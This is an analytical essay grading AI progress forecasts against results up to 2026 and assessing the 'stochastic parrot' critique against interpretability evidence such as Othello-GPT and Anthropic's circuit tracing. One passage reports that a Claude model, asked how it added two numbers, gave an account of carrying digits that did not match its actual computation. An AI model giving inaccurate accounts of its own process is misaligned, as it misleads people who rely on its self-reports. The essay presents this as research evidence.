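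Hardly anyone did much better. Todd had put the chance of the breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Schmidt made that prediction in July 2025.

Mathematicians were surprised too, so the low forecasts evidently did not come from ignorance of mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from people in the field. Tim Santens had considered one result, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques used in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

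In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named the Millennium Prize Problems as the sign that it was time to panic. This is his memory of other people's views, and nobody wrote down a probability. Still, it suggests that sceptics considered the problems a serious test before AI passed it, and did not invent the test afterwards.

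LEAP's experts look better on a similar question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median forecast as a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter said 81% and the least optimistic quarter said 30%. Their Brier scores are 0.16 for the median, 0.04 for the optimists and 0.49 for the pessimists. These scores overstate how well the panel did, because the question gave AI until 2040 and counted substantial help as success. Someone who said 60% by 2040 could have thought success in 2026 was almost impossible.

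Judging AI researchers by their worst answer would also mean choosing the evidence after seeing the results. In 2016 the same series of surveys asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their forecasts after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall. By then AI could write school essays but still could not fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds. The researchers who answered in 2024 were badly wrong about mathematics, but that does not show that they were wrong about everything else.

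### Forecasters who graded themselves

Todd's review of his own record is useful because he explains his errors. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating company hype. By his own count, about three of the figures he gave for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too low. He later made formal forecasts for LEAP. Three results fell within his predicted ranges or were heading there, and in his two misses he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

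One of his errors was about which trend to extend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in two years, but if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. Predicting that "the trend continues" therefore takes more judgment than it seems to, because the forecaster has to decide where the trend begins.

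His other error was assuming that benchmark scores rise by a steady number of points. He now says that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. A forecaster who expects two more points each year will greatly underestimate scores once they start rising quickly.

The most detailed forecast on the optimists' side is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo had already earned some credit with a 2021 essay that predicted events up to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of its first four years. Alexander helped write AI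 2027, so he is not a neutral judge.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measure progressed compared with the AI 2027 scenario. If a change that takes six months in the scenario took twelve in reality, the pace is 50%. They put the overall pace at about 65%, and raised this to 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, gave a range of 70–90%.

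Part of that rise may come from a change in what they counted. In August they dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which included one of the scenario's clearest misses. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The results also depend on the method of averaging. In February, averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the average over individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. By all of these figures, progress was behind the scenario, as its authors admit.

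The scenario was wrong about politics and public opinion as well as about speed. In it, the Chinese government is merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but its authors see no sign that this has happened. They say their biggest error was their forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public mind, and respondents to the AI Digest survey made the same mistake. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research when the scenario began.

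*AI 2027*'s central prediction is that AI will automate coding and then AI research, and the dates it gives for this have not arrived. Both lead authors' median forecasts for coding automation were later than 2027. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The grading so far shows that measurable progress has been roughly three-quarters as fast as in the scenario, which many people thought absurd. It can't test the part people argue about, which is what happens once AI does most of the research.

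Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report, *Situational Awareness*, has a similar mix of settled and unsettled claims. It projected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, slightly less than the figure Matthews quotes, and both are too low. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks 22 of Aschenbrenner's predictions, puts capital spending by four large technology companies at about $224 billion in 2024, $413 billion in 2025 and more than $700 billion in 2026. These totals include some non-AI spending. The site also uses AI to help score predictions, so its verdicts deserve less weight than its figures. Aschenbrenner's most famous claim, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", is hard to prove wrong because of its wording, as is Todd's "might".

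Optimists have underestimated revenue as well as investment. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

Such comparisons depend on how companies count sales through partners. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted those sales in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's usual method gives about $50 billion. Reducing Anthropic's $65 billion in the same proportion would give about $46 billion, still more than AI 2027 predicted. It is less certain that the superforecasters' forecast was too low, because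 a stricter count could bring July's $100 billion below the $90 billion they forecast for December. Todd's forecast may have been too high, since his median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies made the boldest short-term claims, and several missed their deadlines. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tests a generous reading, that he meant only code at his own company, and concludes that the claim was still not true seven months later. Redwood Research is an AI safety non-profit that often takes the prospect of rapid progress seriously, so it is not a habitual critic of such claims.

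xAI founder Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That did not happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks as missed a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site aims to collect the loudest predictions, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence of how often company leaders are right.

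Todd is kinder to the leaders. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. Read that way, Amodei's claim about code should come true before the autumn of 2026. Surveys cited by the AI Futures Project give this view some support. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding 1.25 times with a model from September 2025, and four times with one from the following April. Staff may well exaggerate, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was only about two. A speed-up also isn't the same as the share of code that AI writes. But the increase fits a prediction that was too early better than one that was baseless.

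Being a year early is a small error for many purposes, but it would have been a large one for a business that dismissed its programmers in mid-2025 because of Amodei's claim. On benchmarks and mathematics, the leaders came closer than most of LEAP's experts, who predicted far less progress. Todd's suggested discount has a weakness as a guide to the future, because he worked it out after seeing the results, mostly from claims that looked about a year ahead.

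Anthropic made its most important forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of the date, quotes Anthropic's definition of powerful AI as having intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The Riemann proof makes it easier to believe that AI will reach that level in mathematics than in biology or engineering. Multiplying the forecast wait by the same factor of one to three would put powerful AI between late 2026 and early 2031.

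## What the stochastic parrot critique says

Step 2 of the argument claims that the critics denied AI would progress this fast. The best-known critique comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors, who developed it in two papers. The earlier one came out eight months before the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", and it contains most of the philosophy. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to researchers and journalists who wrote that the newest language models "understood" text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

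They were writing mainly about BERT, a Google model, and GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. They agreed that such models were setting new records every year and might become important parts of a system that does understand language. But they compared the field to people climbing fast, but possibly up the wrong hill.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller's argument depends on two definitions. *Form* is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is what someone uses the form to convey. Understanding an expression means working out that intent.

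A speaker's intent concerns something outside language. A person who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window opened. Listeners also use what they know about the situation to work out the intent. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person has to infer that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

The paper's most famous passage is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

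Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied with that. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks. A begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

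Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with a bear attack, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" When they put the question in a story about a survival expert, the advice in one of the model's continuations was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

A second thought experiment uses Java code instead of an octopus. Suppose a model is trained on all the correct Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, but its data doesn't include what any of them does when it runs. Someone then asks it to run one. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous, and say that is their point. However clever the model was, it would fail because its data lacked the necessary information.

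The argument has four premises, and each has met an objection:

1. A language model learns only from form. Today's chatbots don't fit this description, because companies also train them on human ratings and often on images. Bender and Koller accept that systems with such extra information might learn some meaning, to the extent that the information reflects what people intended. They make a similar concession about Java, since many programs on GitHub come with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. These concessions protect the argument by narrowing it. Human ratings plausibly count as extra information, because a rater judges whether an answer did what the request was for.

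2. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Some people would say that this definition decides the question in advance, and that meaning might instead consist in how words relate to one another. Bender and Koller reply that such relations leave out the main purpose of language, which is to convey intents. When philosophers say that "meaning is use", they add, they are talking about what people do with words in the world, and not about patterns in a collection of text. The definition is reasonable, but readers who reject it have no reason to accept the conclusion.

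3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover that relation. The octopus heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model reads survival manuals, physics textbooks and thousands of accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text makes no difference. People always have new things to say, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a system that finds general patterns doesn't need to memorise every reply. The octopus already does this when it notices that "coconut" and "mango" turn up in similar messages.

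4. Convincing answers don't show that a system has learned meaning, because people read meaning into them. The obvious objection is that models do well on tests of understanding and must have learned something. Bender and Koller agree, but call it a "potentially useful, but incomplete" reflection of meaning. They cite an experiment in which BERT's score on a test about arguments fell to chance once researchers changed the questions so that particular words no longer gave the answers away. That is good evidence about BERT, but it says little about later models, which need tests of their own.

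The first three premises imply the conclusion that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. The fourth explains why a system that has not learned meaning could still fool people.

Bender and Koller also discuss whether children learn language just by listening. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up the distinctive sounds of Mandarin from a person who played with them, but not from a recording on a screen. These findings are evidence that children need other people to learn a language. They don't show that every possible learner does, and no child has read as much text as a language model is trained on.

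### The 2021 paper and its warnings

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether language models could be too big. Two of its four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, worked at Google, which reportedly fired both because of the paper, according to *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025).

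Most of the paper is about the costs and harms of ever larger models. Its main warnings were:

- Large models use a great deal of energy and money. One estimate put the emissions from developing a single model, including an automated search for the best design, at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what an average person causes in 57 years. Training BERT once took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. The authors said that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit.
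- A huge dataset can still represent only some people. Developers chose GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters that removed pages containing certain sexual words could also remove discussions by gay and transgender people. Models then repeat the prejudices in what is left.
- Developers were collecting more text than anyone could examine. The authors called this "documentation debt" and recommended collecting only as much as a project could afford to document.
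- Researchers were spending their time on beating benchmarks with large models instead of finding out how to build systems that understand language. About 26% of a sample of papers from leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT.
- People would take fluent text from a model as the words of someone who meant them. This could lead them to trust it too much, and it could help anyone who wanted to produce propaganda.

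"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines the term "stochastic parrot" as part of a warning about how people read machine-generated text. Readers form a picture of the writer and of what the writer is trying to convey, even when no writer exists. The paper argues that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. It concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how likely they are to go together but "without any reference to meaning".

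The critique does not imply that progress would stall. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said that the newest models had improved steadily with larger size and more data, and predicted that models would keep growing as long as larger ones performed better. It denied that these gains amounted to understanding. On language tests, it said, "no actual language understanding is taking place", and a model that did well had cheated its way through.

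In late 2020, few people used language models to write text. The models mostly ran inside other systems, such as speech recognition, where they helped choose between possible transcripts. Bender recalls in the 2025 interview article that the authors felt they were on thin ice with this part of the paper, because the danger depended on a use that had hardly begun.

### How the authors explain the phrase now

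Bender says in a May 2026 Medium essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, that the phrase is a description or a metaphor and was never an empirical hypothesis. She therefore thinks it makes no sense to say that new results have disproved it, or to complain that it is unfalsifiable.

This is a fair defence of the phrase "stochastic parrot", since no experiment can refute a metaphor. It works less well for the definition, which makes factual claims about language models, such as that their text has no basis in any model of the world. A description can be wrong even when nobody offers it as a hypothesis, as when someone describes a whale as a fish.

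Salvaggio (2026), who went through the definition sentence by sentence, defends that statement by reading it narrowly. A chatbot connected to live railway data can tell a passenger whether a train has left, but the data reaches the model as more text, so he thinks the connection makes the model more useful without changing much about meaning. He finds it harder to defend the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's mind, because companies work hard to fit their models' answers to an imagined reader.

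Bender also says that "stochastic parrots" refers to language models, not to "AI", a term she thinks doesn't refer to anything in particular. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people use "AI" for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text. She made the same correction to IEEE Spectrum in June, according to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026).

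In March 2026, Mitchell published an essay on Medium called *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. Mitchell co-wrote the 2021 paper, so that paper is not a sound source for the claim that AI in general is a stochastic parrot. Mitchell still sees a large difference between people and machines. In written testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) argued that machine learning is not just like human learning, and that the ability to speak human languages does not emerge by magic.

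The 2020 octopus argument covers systems that learn only to predict text and exempts those that learn from more. Bender applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" more widely. In the October 2024 interview, she called the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing". Companies train such products well beyond text prediction, so the octopus argument alone doesn't show that the phrase fits them.

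She also saw a problem with using the noun "parrot". The paper drew on the image of the bird and had a parrot emoji in its title, but real parrots surely have inner lives of some kind. She now thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor. "Stochastic" means that the repetition is random, following probabilities, which is why a model's output is seldom a word-for-word copy of its training data. She said that people who identify with AI took the phrase as an insult to AI, then began using it to insult other people. She considers it "just a description" when applied to a language model.

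### From definition to dismissal

The phrase spread far beyond the paper. Sam Altman of OpenAI tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which Bender took as an attempt to make the systems look better by making people look simpler. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM".

By then many people were using the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss AI as a whole. Ray and Guest (2026), themselves strong critics of the technology, describe a habit of using it to counter hype in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*. They think this habit misses the important questions of what kind of work the systems do and who pays for it.

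A much-discussed example of the dismissal is Tyler Austin Harper's June 2025 article in The Atlantic. He called AI a con and said that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, because they only guess which word is likely to come next. He kept promoting the article as an answer to people who expect AI to transform employment soon. But a claim about understanding can't support a forecast about jobs without further argument, because an employer deciding whether to replace a worker cares about the quality of the work.

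The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) replies to Harper and classes such statements as "highbrow misinformation". The philosopher Joseph Heath coined the term for claims about climate change that are rarely false as worded but leave educated readers with a false picture. The reply says that predicting text is only the first stage of training, and that the parrot phrase dates from when the later stages were still new. In those stages, companies train a model to follow instructions and to prefer answers that people approve of.

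The article's writer showed the difference by installing a version of GPT-2 that had been through only the first stage of training. When asked who was president in 1880, it continued the sentence in the style of a history book and invented the details. When told to answer in verse, it treated the instruction as text to continue. Current chatbots answer the question and try to write in verse.

The comparison mixes two differences, because GPT-2 is also tiny by today's standards, and a modern model that had completed only the first stage of training would probably do much better. One reader also objected that every language model predicts the next word at every stage, and that later training only changes the predictions. The reader is talking about how the text is produced, while the writer is talking about what the training rewarded. "It just predicts the next word" is true in the reader's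 sense, since chatbots still produce text one fragment at a time, according to probabilities, but it is misleading about the training. After the later stages, those probabilities no longer estimate what would come next on the internet, and instead favour answers that scored well in training.

Some critics of AI have dropped the phrase "stochastic parrot" for practical reasons. Salvaggio says in *on flocks* that using it brings "a hundred AI bros" to explain that language models don't work that way, which isn't worth the trouble when other metaphors are available. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, he accepts that systems which write and run code have improved, and argues that admitting this makes criticism more precise.

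### Four readings of the phrase

People who call a language model a stochastic parrot may be describing how it works, denying that it grasps meaning, predicting what it won't be able to do, or warning its users. Only the prediction conflicts with recent rapid progress.

As a description of the mechanism, "stochastic parrot" means that a model assembles text according to probabilities learned from other text. Bender and the reader who objected to The Argument both hold this view. Altman's joke also describes models this way, and people too. *My case against Stochastic Parrots* disputes even this description, arguing that the randomness is mostly a computational convenience and that models can produce text that isn't just a recombination of their training text.

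The description also leaves out what a model has to learn in order to predict well. On slides for a talk, Bender (2024) wrote that a large language model "learns" only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. That accurately summarizes the first stage of training, but a model that has to continue "three plus five equals" will do better if it can add.

The thesis about meaning is that a model has no access to what words are about, however well it uses them. Bender and Koller argued for it, and deBoer holds a strong form of it, in which a model's abilities are irrelevant. Salvaggio, whose view is similar, compares the model to a dog, which "can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". He says much of the training data consists of people sharing their thoughts, but the model gets only the surface of this.

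A capability ceiling claim is a claim that language models cannot do some stated task or will soon stop improving. The 2021 definition contains no such claim, but Bender has made some elsewhere. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, she and Koller asked GPT-2 five times to complete "Three plus five equals", and it never gave eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". Today's chatbots add easily, though one could argue that they are not "pure" LMs in Bender and Koller's sense.

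Bender made another such claim in the 2024 interview. Eric Schmidt had told Stanford students to ask a language model to copy TikTok, take its users and music, and write the program in 30 seconds. She replied that nobody could instruct a model to do that, and that Schmidt didn't understand how the models work. She was right that no program can simply take a social network's users, but she also objected to the programming part. The public radio station WHYY reports in *Artificial voices sound like us* that she also says these systems do not reason or create. Harper goes furthest, because he uses how the models work as a reason to expect little effect on jobs.

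Bender and her three co-authors warned in 2021 that people readily see a mind behind fluent text. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe a system by what people use it for, and to name the people who act instead of crediting the system with the action. The warning doesn't depend on the octopus argument, because someone who thinks today's models do understand language can still worry about a lonely user who believes that a chatbot loves them, or a patient who assumes that somebody is accountable for its medical advice.

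## Can the stochastic parrot critique be shown false?

Rapid progress counts against people who call language models stochastic parrots only if the phrase rules out some of that progress. In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must be testable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. For example, "All swans are white" is testable because a black swan would contradict it, whereas "Swans may surprise us" fits every swan anyone could find.

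The criterion is connected to likelihood ratios. A view that rules out an event gives it a very low probability, so the view becomes much less credible relative to its rivals if the event happens and somewhat more credible if it doesn't. No outcome can change the credibility of a view that fits every outcome equally well.

Even a failed prediction doesn't always refute the claim behind it. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, only together with other assumptions, any of which could be wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. In 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers searched for another unknown planet, but there was none, and this time the laws were wrong. Popper accepted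 changing an assumption to save a theory, as long as people could test the new assumption separately.

Critics of language models have faced the same choice. GPT-3 improved after OpenAI released it in 2020. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) noted that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to label data, and concluded that they were correcting the answers by hand because the model knew nothing about the real world. This explanation is testable because corrections by hand would help only with questions the contractors had seen.

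*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) describes a rerun of 80 questions that testers had first used in 2020. The newer version of GPT-3 gave far fewer absurd answers, though it still made subtler mistakes. OpenAI is unlikely to have casually patched the answers to so many questions. New questions would still have made a better test, because a determined sceptic could suspect that OpenAI had prepared for questions that were two years old.

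### What the mechanism rules out

"Stochastic parrot" accurately describes how chatbots write, but the description rules out very little. It would be false for a program that looked up answers in a hand-written database, and no language model works that way.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post that separates seven versions of the critique, reads the 2021 definition as the stronger claim that a language model is a *Markov chain*. Here that means a table of how often each fragment of text follows each sequence of earlier fragments. Older language models worked roughly like this, usually with sequences of five words or fewer. The post declares this version of the critique refuted.

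GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 text fragments and could process up to 1,024 of them at once. A table listing what follows every possible sequence of 1,024 fragments would need 50,257^1,024 rows, or about 10^4,814, and almost none of those sequences have ever occurred. To predict what follows a sequence that wasn't in its training data, a model needs patterns that carry over from other sequences.

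A commenter on the post replies that the 2021 paper never made the Markov claim, and the text supports this. Bender and colleagues distinguish older models from *transformers*, the design that GPT-2 and its successors use, and acknowledge that transformers draw on much more context. But their definition describes a model as stitching together sequences "it has observed in its vast training data". If a sequence means anything longer than a word or two, a model that reliably handles new sequences is evidence against that description.

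### Sums and bears

Bender and Koller made the clearest capability claim in an appendix to their 2020 paper, where GPT-2 failed five times to complete "Three plus five equals". They chose the problem because some reading tests include sums, and they thought sums required a model to connect language to something outside it, in this case numbers. They called the problem beyond "any pure LM", so a system that could add after being trained only to predict text would show the claim to be false.

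Such a system, GPT-3, already existed when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had described it at the end of May. The original version was trained only to predict text, so training on human ratings can't explain its results. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it got all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The commenter who rejected the Markov reading calls the arithmetic claim a favourite example of capabilities that sceptics didn't expect, and adds that the standard has since been raised.

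Bender and Koller can keep their main thesis if they give up the assumption that adding requires meaning. The web is full of sums, and the rules of addition can be stated as rules about symbols, so perhaps a model can learn to add from form alone. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that a model's ability to add can no longer be used to test the thesis.

Suppose a reader was 70% sure of the thesis that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, and 90% sure that adding requires meaning, with the two independent. GPT-3's success shows that they can't both be true. Three combinations remain:

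- The thesis is true and the assumption is false: 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%.
- The thesis is false and the assumption is true: 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.
- Both are false: 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%.

If GPT-3's success was equally likely under all three, the reader's confidence in the thesis should fall from 70% to 7/37, or about 19%. A reader who had been only 60% sure that adding required meaning should still be about 48% sure of the thesis. How far confidence should fall therefore depends on how strongly a person had linked the thesis to arithmetic beforehand, and Bender and Koller had linked them strongly enough to say so in print.

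The octopus's failure with the bear is a vaguer prediction. It implies that a system trained only on text can keep up a conversation but will fail when someone needs practical help in an unfamiliar situation. GPT-2 behaved this way. A better test for current systems than the bear is a problem that a soothing reply can't solve, where someone can check whether the help worked.

The Argument's columnist describes using Claude to alter the code of a video game. She had added about three dozen minor characters when the game crashed, and she told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the message, identified the fault and changed the code. This got the game working again, which a reply like the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" would not have done.

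A reader of the column had a worse experience when Claude added a major feature to his project with bugs so subtle that he might as well have written the feature himself. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence of what models can do than the experiences of two users, because nobody had written down the answers for a model to copy and computers checked the reasoning.

None of this strictly refutes the octopus argument, since Claude learned from more than text. GPT-3's arithmetic is a fairer test. But anyone who exempts Claude from the argument for this reason can't also use it to predict what Claude will fail to do.

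### A board inside the network

Another testable claim in the 2021 paper is that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Bender and colleagues rule such a model out because nothing in the training involves conveying thoughts to a listener, which they say a machine can't do anyway.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea using the board game Othello as a simple stand-in for the world. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because of these changes, a person with only a list of the moves would have to replay the game to know what the board looks like.

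The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves, treating each game as a sentence and each playable square as one of 60 words. They didn't give the network the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it that square C4 was next to B4. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on roughly 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

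To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with the move C5, one of the four possible openings. The new copy's error rate was only 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data. Some of those sequences lead to board positions that also occur in other games, but the network was trained only on moves, so it could not have memorised the positions directly.

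Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used *probes*, small programs that learn to read a particular fact from the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. Each probe classified a square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives each kind of probe's lowest error rate across the network's layers.

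| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe could recover almost the whole board. But such a probe can do some calculation of its own, so it might have been working out the board instead of reading it from the network. And even if the information was in the network, the network might not have been using it.

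The researchers answered the second doubt by intervening. They took the network's internal state in the middle of a game and adjusted it until the probe reported a slightly different board, with one disc changed from white to black, for example. The adjustment was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the internal state, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α is the size of each step. They repeated this at each later layer, because otherwise the network would partly restore the original board. Its predictions then shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, with far fewer mistakes than if it had continued from the original one. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network was therefore using the board to choose its moves.

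Later work largely removed the first doubt. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white, while the network tracks "mine" and "yours", which swap colours on every turn. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" were highly accurate by the fourth layer. A linear probe only takes weighted sums, so it has little ability to compute the board itself.

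In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples, and found that different models had learned similar features.

These results contradict the claim that a system trained only on sequences can't have a model of what produced them. The reason given in 2021, the lack of a listener, doesn't support that claim. It is a reason to deny that a machine intends to communicate, but Othello-GPT had no listener either and still came to represent the board. The experiments don't show that chatbots have a good model of the real world, because a list of Othello moves determines the position exactly, while text about the world is incomplete and often false.

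### Maps or patchworks

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot in public use, reached particular answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it were relying on a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

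The researchers also found that the model can plan for a word several steps ahead, even though it produces one word at a time. Before writing the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model had already activated a feature for "rabbit", a possible rhyme, and it then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

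The same paper contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, which matches what people write about addition but not what the model had done. The researchers also got a satisfying account from their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

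In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something similar in several smaller models. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range, and many of these rough rules together produced the correct sum. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". The rules go beyond memorisation, since they work for sums the model has never seen. But they aren't the general method for addition, so there is less reason to expect them to keep working on much longer numbers.

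Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying laws. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample to another. In Othello, they found that models tended to treat different boards as alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. Such a model keeps the information needed for the next prediction but may lose distinctions that matter for another task.

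Both sets of findings can be true, because a language model can have a real internal model of one domain and rely on shortcuts in another, or do both within the same domain. The evidence rules out the claim that language models have no internal models of anything. It doesn't settle how complete those models are, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a system in an unfamiliar situation. An odd method of adding 36 and 59 does no harm, but a navigation system that had learned the usual routes and not the map could fail when a road closed.

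### Why no score settles meaning

The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and what someone uses it to convey. A test score measures what a system produces, so a system could score perfectly even if that relation were absent, as deBoer acknowledges.

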